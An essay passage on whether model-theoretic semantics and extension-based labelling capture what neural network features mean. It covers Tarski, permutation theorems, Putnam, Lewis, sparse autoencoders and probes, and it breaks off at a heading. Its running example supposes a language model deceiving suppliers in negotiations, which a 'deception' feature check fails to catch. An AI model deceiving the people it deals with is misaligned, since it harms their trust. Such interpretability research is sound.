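# Does Model-Theoretic Semantics Capture What an AI's Concepts Mean?

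## Extensions, intensions and the features of neural networks

Model-theoretic semantics is a theory of meaning from mathematical logic. It gives the meaning of each expression in a language by pairing it with an object built out of sets. The simplest version pairs a name with the thing it stands for, and a predicate (an expression like "is yellow", which is true or false of things) with the set of things it is true of. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, "yellow ball" is paired with the overlap between the set of yellow things and the set of balls. Logicians developed the theory for formal languages, starting from the Polish logician Alfred Tarski's work in the 1930s, and philosophers and linguists began applying it to languages like English in the late 1960s.

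Interpretability researchers, who study what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does, often do something that looks much the same. They find a pattern of activity inside the network, collect the inputs on which it occurs, and infer from those inputs what the pattern means. If it occurs on pictures of dogs, for example, they conclude that it means "dog".

Suppose an interpreter studies a language model (a network that produces text by continuing it) and finds a pattern that occurs when the model processes a bank's warning about fake emails, a scene from a spy novel, a con man's memoir and a newspaper report on a fraud trial. She labels the pattern "deception". Months later, a colleague uses the same model to negotiate with suppliers and wants to know whether it is deceiving them. He checks ten thousand messages for the pattern, finds it in none, and concludes that the model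 has been honest.

Whether he is entitled to that depends on what the pattern stands for. He has decent evidence if it stands for deception, but he has learned almost nothing if it stands for trickery as a topic, or for words like "fake" and "fraud", because a message can mislead a supplier without mentioning trickery. All of these readings fit the texts that the interpreter looked at, so she had to pick one. He then relied on her choice for the kind of text where the readings lead to different conclusions.

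### Structures, satisfaction and truth

Tarski's 1933 definition of truth dealt almost entirely with languages whose sentences already had meanings. The version now in use comes from a 1956 paper by Tarski and Robert Vaught, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*, it differs in the vocabulary of its languages. Logical words such as "and" and "not" always keep the same meaning, and variables have no meaning of their own. Names and predicates have no meaning until someone applies the language to a particular structure, so a sentence can be true in one structure and false in another. For example, "Engines emit CO2" is true if "engines" is assigned the set of fossil-fuel motors and false if it is assigned the set of electric ones.

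A structure has two parts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* writes as a pair. One part is a non-empty set of objects, the domain $D$. The other is an interpretation function $I$, which gives each name a member of $D$ and each one-place predicate a subset of $D$. (A two-place predicate like "is heavier than" gets a set of ordered pairs.) Let the domain hold five animals: a dog, a hen, a trout, a jellyfish and a sponge. The language has the name "Rex" and three predicates, $H$ for "has a heart", $K$ for "has a kidney" and $W$ for "lives in water". The interpretation function is this:

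- $I(\text{Rex})$ = the dog
- $I(H)$ = {dog, hen, trout}
- $I(K)$ = {dog, hen, trout}
- $I(W)$ = {trout, jellyfish, sponge}

"Rex has a heart" is true in this structure because the dog is a member of $I(H)$. Sentences with "every" are harder. Truth for a long sentence ought to depend on its shorter parts, but "everything has a heart" is $\forall x\,Hx$, and once the $\forall x$ is off, what remains is $Hx$, "it has a heart", which is neither true nor false until someone says what "it" is. Tarski's way round this was to define a different relation first. An assignment $s$ gives each variable a member of the domain, and the definition states, for each form of sentence, which assignments satisfy it:

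- $s$ satisfies $Hx$ if and only if $s(x)$ is a member of $I(H)$, and likewise for $K$ and $W$.
- $s$ satisfies "not $\varphi$" if and only if $s$ does not satisfy $\varphi$.
- $s$ satisfies "$\varphi$ and $\psi$" if and only if $s$ satisfies both.
- $s$ satisfies "if $\varphi$ then $\psi$" if and only if $s$ fails to satisfy $\varphi$ or does satisfy $\psi$.
- $s$ satisfies "for all $x$, $\varphi$" if and only if $\varphi$ holds under every assignment that agrees with $s$ except perhaps on $x$.

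A sentence with no free variables is true in the structure when every assignment satisfies it. For example, "everything that lives in water has a heart", or $\forall x(Wx \rightarrow Hx)$, is false because the jellyfish is in $I(W)$ but not in $I(H)$. The conditional does hold for the dog and the hen, which are not in $I(W)$, and for the trout, which is in both sets. "Everything with a heart has a kidney" is true because the dog, the hen and the trout are in the extensions of both predicates and the other two animals are in neither. Its converse is true for the same reason.

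Only the first of these clauses depends directly on the predicate $H$, and it uses only the set $I(H)$. Since $I(K)$ is the same set, the same assignments satisfy $Hx$ and $Kx$. Every other clause depends only on which assignments satisfy the parts of a formula. Replacing $H$ with $K$ in any sentence of this language therefore preserves its truth value, so the structure does not distinguish "has a heart" from "has a kidney".

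The definition also doesn't explain why $H$ has the value it has, since whoever sets up the structure stipulates $I$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning* (2015) distinguishes two tasks a theory of meaning might have: specifying what the words of a language mean, and explaining which facts about speakers, history or the world make them mean it. Philosophers often call the second task metasemantics. Tarski's definition does neither for predicates like $H$, because it takes their values as given and works equally well whatever those values are.

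### Same extension, different meaning

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) used the example of hearts and kidneys to distinguish the meaning of a predicate from its extension, the set of all the things it is true of. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", he wrote, are "perhaps alike in extension but unlike in meaning". The "perhaps" is sensible, since zoologists could disagree about which invertebrate organs count as hearts. There is no such doubt in the domain of five animals, because the structure gives both predicates the same set. Predicates with the same extension are called coextensive.

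"Has a heart" and "has a kidney" apply to the same set of animals, but there are two reasons to say that their meanings differ. The first is that people had to cut animals open to learn that the sets are the same. They couldn't have learned it by thinking about the words, whereas anyone who understands "bachelor" and "unmarried man" can see without a survey that they apply to the same people. Quine drew the line in roughly this way, saying that the agreement between heart and kidney rests on accidental matters of fact. The second reason is that if a sixth animal with a heart and no kidney joined the domain, the two extensions would differ, but neither phrase would have changed its meaning. "Has a heart" would still mean having an organ that pumps blood, and "has a kidney" would still mean having one that filters it.

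That instruction, the condition a thing has to meet for the word to apply to it, is informally the word's intension. The distinction between intension and extension is old and has had many names. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* traces it through "comprehension" and "denotation" in the Port-Royal Logic, John Stuart Mill's "connotation" and "denotation", and Gottlob Frege's *Sinn* and *Bedeutung*, usually translated "sense" and "reference". The philosopher Rudolf Carnap chose the terms "intension" and "extension", and formally defined intensions as functions from possible worlds to extensions.

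Quine is an odd source of support for intensions, though, because he thought meanings were obscure entities that philosophy could probably do without, and he argued that attempts to explain sameness of meaning were circular. He also remarked that for most purposes, agreement in extension is as close to sameness of meaning as anyone needs to get. This is reasonable, and it is the best defence of explaining a predicate, or a pattern in a network, by listing what it applies to. A vet who treats only the dog, the hen and the trout can use the two predicates interchangeably for a whole career, but they may differ on a new animal. The colleague in the "deception" case faces this problem thousands of times, because his messages to suppliers are unlike anything in the collection used to label the pattern.

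### How researchers find a feature and give it a label

A network turns its input into a list of numbers, and each layer turns that list into another. These numbers are the network's activations. If a layer has $n$ of them, its state on a given input is a point in $n$-dimensional space. To a first approximation, a feature is a unit or direction in that space that corresponds to something about the input and that the network uses to do its task.

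Early hopes rested on single units, or neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describe neurons in image networks that respond cleanly to curves, but note that in large language models a clean neuron seems to be rare. Many neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated things. Their explanation is that a network represents features as directions, and that it packs in more directions than it has neurons. If feature $i$ has direction $W_i$ and is active to degree $x_i$, the layer's state is the sum

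$$x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + x_3W_3 + \dots$$

A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles can grow exponentially with $n$. A network can use these directions to represent more features than it has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. The features then interfere with one another, so when one is active, others look slightly active too. If features are rare enough, the benefit of representing more of them outweighs this interference. In one of the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, five features shared two dimensions, with their directions forming the points of a pentagon. Superposition is why interpreters need special tools to extract features.

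One such tool is the sparse autoencoder. It is a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Given an activation vector $x$ with, say, 4,000 entries, it computes a much longer vector $f$ with perhaps 100,000 entries, none of them negative, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from $f$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

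ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. In a standard version, training adjusts the weights to minimise $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$, usually while holding the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ to a fixed length. The first term penalises inaccurate copying, and the second penalises activity in $f$, which pushes the autoencoder to use few active entries on any one input. Each entry of $f$ is a candidate feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction in the original network. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that the method was working on networks with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

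Researchers don't tell a sparse autoencoder which concepts to look for, which is much of its appeal. But they do choose its size and the value of $\lambda$, and these choices affect how fine-grained its features are. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that the field has no principled way to choose among the resulting decompositions, and they doubt that there must be a single correct one.

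To build a probe, the researcher first picks a concept, then collects texts and marks each as an instance or a non-instance. She runs them through the network, records the activations, and fits a simple classifier to them, typically one that computes $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the output is near 1 for the instances and near 0 for the rest. The vector $w$ is a direction in activation space, so a probe also yields a feature. Barez and colleagues list many early probes for properties such as syntactic categories and sentence length. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but it does not show that the network uses it.

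Researchers assign labels at different stages in the two methods. A sparse autoencoder's features initially have only numbers. To label one, a researcher runs a large sample of text through the network, reads the texts on which the feature was most active (its activating examples) and writes a word or phrase that covers them. Language models now often do the reading and labelling, and researchers can score a label by how well it predicts the feature's activity on other texts. With a probe, the researcher labels the texts before training. The probe then learns anything else the marked texts share along with the intended concept.

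A classifier's label can imply more than its training data supports, as in an example that Williams and colleagues discuss. In a 2023 paper titled "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying", Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported that they could decode from a network's activations whether a statement in its input was true. On the usual philosophical account, a lie is a false statement that the speaker does not believe, and to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to believe something false. Jokes, novels and honest mistakes contain falsehoods that are not lies. A seller who leaves out a damaging fact can deceive without saying anything false. So "false", "lie" and "deceptive" have different extensions, and training a classifier only on truth and falsehood gives it no basis for distinguishing lies from honest mistakes.

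### Vehicle and content

Researchers use the word "feature" for two different things. Sometimes a feature is a part of the network, such as a neuron or a direction, as when researchers say that a feature fires or that they have switched one off. It can also be a property of the network's input, such as being a curve or being about the Golden Gate Bridge. Elhage and colleagues use the word this way when they speak of "features of the input" that directions represent.

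Williams and colleagues recommend a distinction from philosophy of mind between a *vehicle*, the internal item that does the representing, and its *content*, what it represents. In the sentence "the cat is asleep", the word "cat" is a vehicle and the animal is its content. The two are easier to confuse in a network, where the vehicle has no spelling and people refer to it by its supposed content ("the deception feature"). Using "feature" only for the vehicle and "content" for what it represents avoids this confusion. It makes clear that "this feature represents deception" is a claim that could be false, which the name "the deception feature" obscures.

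Once the two are separated, we can also ask what kind of content a feature has. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of a feature and were not entirely satisfied with any of them. Counting any function of the input as a feature seemed too broad, since it would include a mixture like "cat plus car". Counting only properties that people understand seemed too narrow, because a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet described. They settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and conceded that this definition was slightly circular. All three definitions treat contents as properties or something close to them. Williams and colleagues, following the philosopher David Chalmers, add that an internal state might represent a whole proposition, such as that Paris is the capital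 of France, and that a system might believe a proposition or intend to make it true. Asking which things it applies to is at least the right sort of question about a property, but not about a proposition. In Tarski's scheme, the value of a whole sentence is just true or false, so we can learn very little from it about the sentence's subject matter.

### What it is to identify a feature with an extension

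A feature has an activation $a(t)$ on each input $t$, and it counts as active when $a(t)$ exceeds a chosen threshold $\theta$. The inputs that activate the feature form the set $E = \{t : a(t) > \theta\}$, which is its extension. Identifying the feature with its extension means holding that $E$ alone determines what the feature represents, namely whatever the members of $E$ have in common and other inputs lack.

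Put that way, the claim has consequences that few interpreters would accept. Two features that are active on the same inputs would have the same content, even if they had different effects later in the network. Two labels that fit the same inputs, as "heart" and "kidney" might, would be equally correct. And a feature could never be active by mistake. If a dog detector responded to a fox at dusk, the extensional claim would imply that the fox belongs to $E$ and that the feature was a detector of dogs and some foxes all along, although it is more natural to say that the detector misfired.

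Most interpreters would therefore say that activating examples are evidence about content and do not constitute it. This position is better, but it changes very little in practice if activating examples are the only evidence anyone collects, because two contents that fit the examples equally well are still equally supported. A list of labels is in effect an interpretation function, with features in place of predicates. But a logician stipulates $I(H)$ and so cannot be wrong about it, while an interpreter who labels feature 41,207 "deception" is guessing at the content the feature already had.

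The phrase "what the feature responds to" is also ambiguous between three sets, and it matters a good deal which one is meant.

The *sample set* contains the inputs that activated the feature in some actual collection. It is finite and known. In a sample of a million texts, for example, the feature may have been active on four hundred, of which the interpreter read the twenty with the strongest activations. Like the five animals in the "has a heart" example, this set is a small domain in which different contents may happen to pick out the same things.

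The *full input set* holds every input that would activate the feature, including those that nobody has tried. For a network with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), there are $50{,}000^{1000}$ texts of 1,000 tokens, or about $10^{4699}$. The network's weights determine the feature's activity on every one, so the set is definite, though nobody could list it. Because it includes texts that no one has written, it can make some of the distinctions that an intension makes. Even if every animal on Earth with a heart had a kidney, someone could write a story about an animal with a heart but no kidney, and a feature for hearts might be active on that story while a feature for kidneys was not.

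The *subject set* holds the things in the world that the inputs are about, such as hearts, kidneys, frauds and bridges. For a few features, like one for French or for being inside quotation marks, these things are the strings that activate the feature. For most of the labels that people care about, they are something else, since a text about a fraud is not itself a fraud. The bank's warning is an honest text about deception, while a message that conceals a defect from a supplier is deceptive without being about deception. The word "deception" could label a feature that is active on texts about deception, on deceptive texts, or on both.

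The interpreter's colleague took a label that she had written for a sample set, assumed that it described the full input set, and read it as a report on the subject set, on whether anyone was in fact being deceived. Getting from the sample to the full set is ordinary induction, which more and better-chosen texts can improve. Getting from texts to frauds is a different kind of step, because it needs an account of what makes an internal state stand for one thing in the world rather than another, which more texts don't provide.

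Discussions of what a network means involve both the words the network outputs and the labels interpreters give its features. When a network writes "kidney" in answer to a medical question, one can ask whether the word refers to kidneys, as it would if a doctor had written it. When an interpreter labels feature 41,207 "kidney", the word does refer to kidneys, but one can ask whether it is the right label for that feature. The two questions can have different answers. A network might use the word "deception" faultlessly although no single feature in it represents deception, or it might have a feature that represents deception but never produce the word.

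## Theorems on why truth does not fix reference

A logician stipulates the interpretation function of a structure, but nobody stipulated one for English, and nobody gives one to a network that learns from text. Knowing whether each sentence of a language is true would not be enough to determine what each word stands for, because a great many interpretations make exactly the same sentences true. "Rex" would name a dog in some of these interpretations and a sponge in others.

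### Moving every object at once

Take a structure with domain $D$ and interpretation function $I$. Let $\pi$ be a permutation of $D$: a mapping that sends each object to an object in $D$, never sends two objects to the same one, and leaves no object out. Now build a second interpretation function, $I^*$, by moving every value along with the objects:

- for a name $c$, $I^*(c) = \pi(I(c))$
- for a predicate $P$, $I^*(P) = \{\pi(d) : d \in I(P)\}$

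We reinterpret two-place predicates in the same way, one pair at a time, and keep the usual meanings of words like "and" and "every". The claim is that every sentence has the same truth value under $I^*$ as under $I$.

The proof takes the clauses for satisfaction one by one. For any assignment $s$, let $s^*$ be the assignment that gives each variable $x$ the object $\pi(s(x))$. We need to show that $s$ satisfies a formula under $I$ exactly when $s^*$ satisfies it under $I^*$.

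1. For $Hx$: if $s(x)$ is in $I(H)$, then $\pi(s(x))$ is in $I^*(H)$, because $I^*(H)$ contains the image of every member of $I(H)$. Conversely, if $\pi(s(x))$ is in $I^*(H)$, it is the image of some member of $I(H)$. Since $\pi$ never sends two objects to the same one, that member is $s(x)$. The same reasoning covers names.
2. For "not $\varphi$", "$\varphi$ and $\psi$" and "if $\varphi$ then $\psi$": these clauses depend only on whether the assignment satisfies the parts, and we have already matched the parts.
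3. For "for all $x$, $\varphi$": this clause considers every assignment that agrees with $s$ except perhaps on $x$. As the value of $x$ runs through the whole domain, so does its image, because $\pi$ leaves nothing out. The starred versions of these assignments are therefore exactly the ones that agree with $s^*$ except perhaps on $x$, and $\varphi$ holds under all of the originals just when it holds under all of the starred ones.

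A sentence with no free variables is true when every assignment satisfies it. Every assignment is the starred version of some assignment, so the sentence is true under $I^*$ exactly when it is true under $I$.

In the structure with five animals, let $\pi$ send the dog to the sponge, the hen to the jellyfish, the trout to the dog, the jellyfish to the trout and the sponge to the hen. The new interpretation function is this:

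- $I^*(\text{Rex})$ = the sponge
- $I^*(H)$ = $I^*(K)$ = {sponge, jellyfish, dog}
- $I^*(W)$ = {dog, trout, hen}

"Rex has a heart" is still true, because the sponge is in $I^*(H)$. "Rex lives in water" is still false, because the sponge is not in $I^*(W)$. "Everything that lives in water has a heart" was false because of the jellyfish and the sponge, and it is still false, now because of their images, the trout and the hen.

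The five animals have 120 permutations. Swapping only the jellyfish and the sponge does not change $I$, since the two belong to the same extensions, so the 120 permutations produce 60 different interpretation functions. The same sentences are true under all 60. For each of the five animals, "Rex" names that animal under twelve of the 60 functions.

A permutation can also move only a few things. In *The Inscrutability of Reference*, Williams (2005) swaps only a person called Billy and the Taj Mahal. "Billy" then refers to the Taj Mahal, and "runs" applies to whatever the permutation maps running things to. If Billy is running, that includes the Taj Mahal, so "Billy is running" is still true. Williams lists versions of the argument going back to 1964 and credits the philosopher Hilary Putnam with making it popular. In a more general proof, Williams also assigns values to "not" and "every" and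 permutes those values. They stay the same, and Tarski once proposed that this invariance is what makes a word logical.

### Truth in every possible world

An obvious objection is that truth values provide little evidence about what words refer to. People who understand "a cat is on a mat" know what would make it true, not only whether it is true. Philosophers often represent this knowledge by the set of possible worlds in which the sentence is true.

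Putnam answered the complaint in a 1981 book with an example that Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, retell. He introduced two new words, "cat\*" and "mat\*", whose extensions depend on what else is going on:

- In worlds with both a cat on a mat and a cherry on a tree, "cat\*" applies to cherries and "mat\*" to trees.
- In worlds with a cat on a mat but no cherry on a tree, they apply to cats and mats.
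- In all other worlds, they apply to things that are never on one another (Abbott and Hauser mention quarks).

"A cat\* is on a mat\*" is true in exactly the worlds where "a cat is on a mat" is true, but in a world like ours the starred sentence is about cherries.

The general result reuses the permutation proof. It takes a permutation $\pi_w$ for each world $w$ and applies it to the values that names and predicates have in $w$. The proof works inside each world separately, so every sentence without modal words like "necessarily" or "might" keeps its truth value in every world. "Necessarily, every cat is an animal" also keeps its truth value, because it depends only on whether "every cat is an animal" is true in the various worlds. The truth value of "something is a dog but might have been a sponge" can change, because it depends on following one object from world to world, and the permutations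 may send that object to different objects in different worlds. If the worlds all contain the same objects, using one permutation throughout solves this. The philosopher Vann McGee has argued that the result does not extend to every language that combines "necessarily" with quantifiers. Williams replies that his version avoids the problem. It also covers tense and words like "I" and "here".

Williams adds that the permutation can change from one occasion of speaking to the next, still without changing any truth conditions. If only truth conditions determine reference, nothing settles whether "Rex" keeps the same referent from one occasion to the next.

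Intensions distinguish "has a heart" from "has a kidney", because some possible animal has one organ without the other. But they don't determine whether "dog" refers to dogs or to sponges. A permutation gives each predicate a new intension, and the new intensions differ from each other just as the old ones did.

### Theories that cannot count their objects

Permutations don't change the number of objects, but when a domain is infinite, a theory's truth doesn't fix even that number. Call a set countable if an endless list (first, second, third and so on) would eventually reach each of its members. The whole numbers are countable, but Georg Cantor proved that the real numbers are not. Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, states the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem for first-order theories, whose quantifiers range over objects only, as in the language above. If the language has countably many expressions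 and some structure makes the theory true, then a countable structure also makes it true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* adds an upward version, on which such a theory, if true in a structure of one infinite size, is true in structures of every infinite size.

Set theory can be true in a structure with countably many objects, even though it proves that the set of real numbers is uncountable. The logician Thoralf Skolem explained in 1922 why this is not a contradiction. "Uncountable" means that no relation matches the members of a set one for one with the whole numbers. Inside the structure, "no relation" covers only the relations in its domain, and the relation that matches its real numbers with the whole numbers is outside that domain.

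Putnam thought that Skolem had found a problem for language in general. He argued that the axioms of set theory don't fix what "set" means, even when combined with everything else people believe and observe. He imagined a record of the correct value of every measurable quantity at every point of space and time with rational coordinates, which is more than anyone could collect. The record contains only countably many facts, and a countable structure can match them all while also making the theory true.

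Putnam then turned to science as a whole. Suppose scientists arrived at an ideal theory that is consistent and agrees with every observation. Because the theory is consistent, Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that some structure makes it true. We can replace the counterparts of observable things in that structure with the actual things, so that words for observable things apply to the right ones. If any interpretation that fits theory and observation counts as intended, then the ideal theory is true under an intended interpretation and cannot be false. But a realist, in Putnam's sense, thinks that even a theory that passed every test might be wrong about the world.

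Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, noticed that this argument hardly needs the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem. If the world has enough things, we can replace the objects in any structure that makes the theory true, one for one, with things in the world, and the copy will make the theory true too. The theorem adds only that any infinite number of things is enough. Lewis finds the conclusion incredible either way, because it means the ideal theory could be wrong only about how many things there are.

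Putnam blamed the problem on the idea that people first have a language, with all its uses, and then need something further to connect it to objects, rather than concluding that nobody can talk about cats. He proposed instead that to understand a sentence is to know how to verify it. On that view, he said, an interpretation on which "cat" applies to dogs is trivially wrong, since we don't intend "cat" to refer to dogs.

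### What a structure does fix

The true sentences still carry a lot of information about how objects are related. Mathematicians measure this information by counting a structure's automorphisms, the permutations that leave its interpretation function unchanged ($I^* = I$).

Four objects in a line, with the single predicate "is to the left of", have only one automorphism, the one that leaves every object in place, because any other permutation changes which objects are to the left of which. Only the first object has nothing to its left, only the second has exactly one object to its left, and so on. Four objects with no relation among them have $4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 24$ automorphisms, and no formula is true of one object and false of another. If the objects are in a line but the only predicate is "is next to", there are two automorphisms, because reversing the line preserves which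 objects are next to which. A formula can then distinguish the objects at the ends from those in the middle, but no formula distinguishes the left end from the right.

A structure whose only automorphism is the identity gives each object a position of its own, but it doesn't determine which object is in which position. Permuting the four objects in the line gives 24 interpretations of "is to the left of", one for each possible order, and the same sentences are true under each.

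That changes once something other than the sentences fixes the predicate. Suppose four objects in a row are named Ann, Bo, Cy and Di, and that "Ann is to the left of Bo", "Bo is to the left of Cy" and "Cy is to the left of Di" are true. If "is to the left of" applies to the pairs that really stand in that relation, only one assignment of the names makes all three sentences true. If the objects had no order, there would be 24 possible assignments, even if we knew that each object had a different name. How much has to be fixed by something other than the sentences therefore depends on the structure. If the structure's only automorphism is the identity, fixing what a few terms refer to can also fix what others refer to.

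An interpreter who labels features already has some of this help. She knows which texts activate feature 41,207, and permuting the things those texts are about does not change that list, so the permutation argument does not affect the feature's full input set. The argument does apply to the step from texts about fraud to actual frauds, where she needs the words in the texts to stand for the right things.

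### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Quine argued that there is no fact of the matter about what individual words refer to, a thesis known as the inscrutability of reference. In his most famous example, from *Word and Object* (1960), a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The natural translation is "rabbit", but the word could also refer to a momentary stage in a rabbit's life, an attached rabbit part such as an ear, or a bit of the single scattered object that all rabbits together make up. The linguist can't distinguish these by pointing, because wherever there is a rabbit, the others are present too. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only after translating the word for "same", and someone who translates "gavagai" as "rabbit part" can translate that word as "belongs to the same rabbit as".

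Williams considers this kind of inscrutability fairly harmless, since nothing in the way people ordinarily think about rabbits chooses between the candidates. The permutation argument threatens something much worse, that "London" might as well refer to Sydney. He sets out the reasoning in three steps:

1. A theory of meaning succeeds if it gives whole sentences the right values.
2. Many different assignments of reference to words give sentences the same values.
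3. So there is no fact of the matter about what the words refer to.

The theorems prove the second step for a wide range of languages. The first step is a philosophical assumption, and someone who finds the conclusion absurd can reject that assumption. Quine accepted the conclusion, but Putnam, as Abbott and Hauser note, found it intolerable and used it to discredit the realist picture that he thought led to it.

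More sentences can sometimes resolve a local indeterminacy of reference. Quine thought he had found such an indeterminacy in Japanese, which puts a short word called a classifier between a number and a noun. The classifier might belong with the number, or it might make the noun countable, much as "head of" does in "five head of cattle". Abbott and Hauser reply that other Japanese sentences show the classifier and the number to be a unit, which settles the interpretation. But more sentences can't rule out a permutation, because the permutation reinterprets them too.

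One can reject the first step by holding that a sentence's value includes more than its truth conditions. On some theories, "Rex has a heart" expresses a structured proposition with Rex himself as a part. An interpretation on which "Rex" names a sponge then gives the sentence the wrong value, even though it gets the truth conditions right. Williams agrees that the permutation argument fails on such theories. But someone still has to explain which facts make the sentence express the proposition about the dog, and he points out that the leading accounts of how sentences get their content explain only their truth conditions.

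### Causes and natural properties

One possible answer is that people say "Rex" because of a dog, not a sponge, since they met the dog, fed him and called him by name. Philosophers have developed this idea into causal theories of reference, on which a word stands for something connected to its use by a suitable chain of causes.

Putnam replied that putting a causal theory into our total theory is "just adding more theory". The permutation argument still works if we add utterances of "Rex" to the domain, along with a predicate "causes" whose extension pairs the dog with one of them. The permutation moves the animals as before and leaves the utterances alone, so the extension now pairs the sponge with that utterance. Since "Rex" now refers to the sponge, "Rex causes this utterance" is still true. Any sentence about how reference depends on causes keeps its truth value too.

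Lewis, following the philosopher Michael Devitt, answered that Putnam had misunderstood what the causal theory requires. The permuted interpretation makes the theory's sentences true, but the theory requires a word to refer to whatever in fact has the right causal connection to its use. The sponge doesn't have that connection, however the permutation reinterprets the word "causes". Putnam can ask what gives the theorist's word "causes" its reference, and she can only answer by using the theory again. That is a weak way to argue, but her theory may still be true, and if it is, her word refers in the way she described whether or not she has convinced anyone.

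Lewis has the stronger argument here. The permutation theorem is about which interpretations fit a set of sentences, and the causal theorist never claimed that fitting sentences was enough. But his reply doesn't show that causation fixes reference, and Lewis himself preferred a different constraint, which he took from G. H. Merrill. Most sets are arbitrary, but a few group things that really are alike, and Lewis held that these few are more eligible to be what our words refer to. Eligibility comes in degrees. The set of silver things is more eligible than the set of metal things, and both are far more eligible than a random collection. On his view, the right interpretation strikes the best balance between making what people say true and giving their words eligible referents.

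In the structure with five animals, eligibility ranks $I$ above $I^*$, because the dog, the hen and the trout are all vertebrates, whereas the sponge, the jellyfish and the dog are a miscellaneous set. But if we compare only sets, eligibility cannot help us choose between "has a heart" and "has a kidney", because both apply to the same set of animals. It also does little to settle what "gavagai" refers to. Lewis conceded that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts are only a little less eligible than rabbits, if they are less eligible at all.

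Van Fraassen (1997), in another paper called *Putnam's Paradox*, says the proposal also requires a commitment to the reality of classes and to a division of them into arbitrary and natural ones. According to Lewis, Putnam called such talk "spooky". Lewis answered that physicists already claim to discover which properties are fundamental, and that ordinary kinds like cats and pencils are natural to a lesser degree because we can define them from the fundamental properties, though only by long chains of definitions. Williams has a more technical objection. Anyone who describes a permuted interpretation starts from the intended one and modifies it, so it unsurprisingly looks less natural. But logicians can also build rival interpretations from scratch, using the methods behind the completeness theorem, and Williams argues that these are a problem for Lewis.

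### What semanticists say is missing

A version of this problem arises for linguists who use model-theoretic semantics. Zimmermann (2014), in *Semantic Values and Model-Theoretic ‘Semantics’*, starts from the fact that if the theory admits a structure, it also admits every copy made by replacing the objects one for one. The theory therefore admits the same structures for English as for a language exactly like it except that "cat" and "mouse" have swapped meanings, so it does not distinguish the two languages. In Zimmermann's view, it captures only relations inside a language, such as which sentences follow from which. Even to derive "nobody is a bachelor" from "everyone is married", the semanticist has to exclude structures that contain married bachelors.

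*What Model Theory Does, and Does Not Do* (Glanzberg 2014) sets out a related argument that Ernest Lepore made in 1983. Speakers of English know that "Ernie is happy" is true if and only if Ernie is happy. In model-theoretic semantics, the sentence is true in a structure if and only if that structure's value for "Ernie" belongs to its value for "happy". Someone could know this about every structure without knowing what "happy" means. Specifying the intended structure would require listing all the happy people, and speakers don't need to know who they are to understand the word.

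Glanzberg replies that current textbooks don't really work this way. In them, "Ann" stands for Ann, and "smokes" stands for the function that gives "true" for anything that smokes and "false" for everything else. This gives the actual reference of "smokes" without mentioning other structures. But it doesn't help anyone who doesn't already understand "smokes", because it explains the word by repeating it without the quotation marks, which philosophers call disquotation. Glanzberg writes, "Disquotation marks places where explanations in our theory give out."

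Mathematical definitions work much better for some other words. "Most dogs bark" is true when the dogs that bark outnumber the dogs that don't, or $|A \cap B| > |A \setminus B|$, where $A$ is the set of dogs and $B$ the set of things that bark. This is close to a complete account of "most", because "most" depends only on the sizes of sets, which a permutation never changes. Adjectives are a mixed case. Semanticists can explain that a door can be half closed but a man can't be half tall because the scale for "closed" has an endpoint and the scale for "tall" doesn't. But they have to mention height to say what the scale for "tall" measures. Glanzberg thinks the central part of the meaning of most nouns and verbs has to come from outside the theory, perhaps from psychology.

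The linguist George Lakoff went further and used Putnam's argument to reject model-theoretic semantics. He required a theory of meaning to guarantee that changing the meanings of a sentence's parts always changes the meaning of the whole. Abbott and Hauser show that English fails this test if a sentence's meaning is its truth conditions. "The woman sold a car to the man" and "the man bought a car from the woman" are true in the same circumstances, although "sold" and "bought" differ in meaning. They add that model-theoretic semantics was only meant to derive the truth conditions of sentences from the referents of words, and can leave it to others to explain where those referents come from. Lewis had already warned in 1970 against mixing semantics with metasemantics, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning*.

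This is a good defence of semantics as linguists practise it. A linguist can leave metasemantics to someone else because she and her readers already know that "cat" refers to cats. An interpreter can't do this with feature 41,207, because nobody speaks the network's internal language and so no one can tell her what the feature stands for.

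## Substitution tests: words with the same extension and different meanings

A word's meaning may include more than which things it applies to. Philosophers check for this with a substitution test. They take a true sentence, replace one expression with another that has the same extension, and see whether the sentence is still true. In the structure with five animals, "has a heart" and "has a kidney" pass the test in every sentence, but that language has only names, predicates and words like "not" and "every". English also has verbs like "believes". Suppose that Ann has felt Rex's heart beating but has never heard of kidneys. "Ann believes that Rex has a heart" is true, but replacing "heart" with "kidney" makes it false.

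This could not happen if a predicate affected the truth of a sentence only through its extension, so it must contribute something else, at least after "believes that". An opaque context is a part of a sentence where such a swap can change the truth value. A failed swap shows that two expressions differ in a way that affects truth, but not how they differ.

### Frege's puzzle

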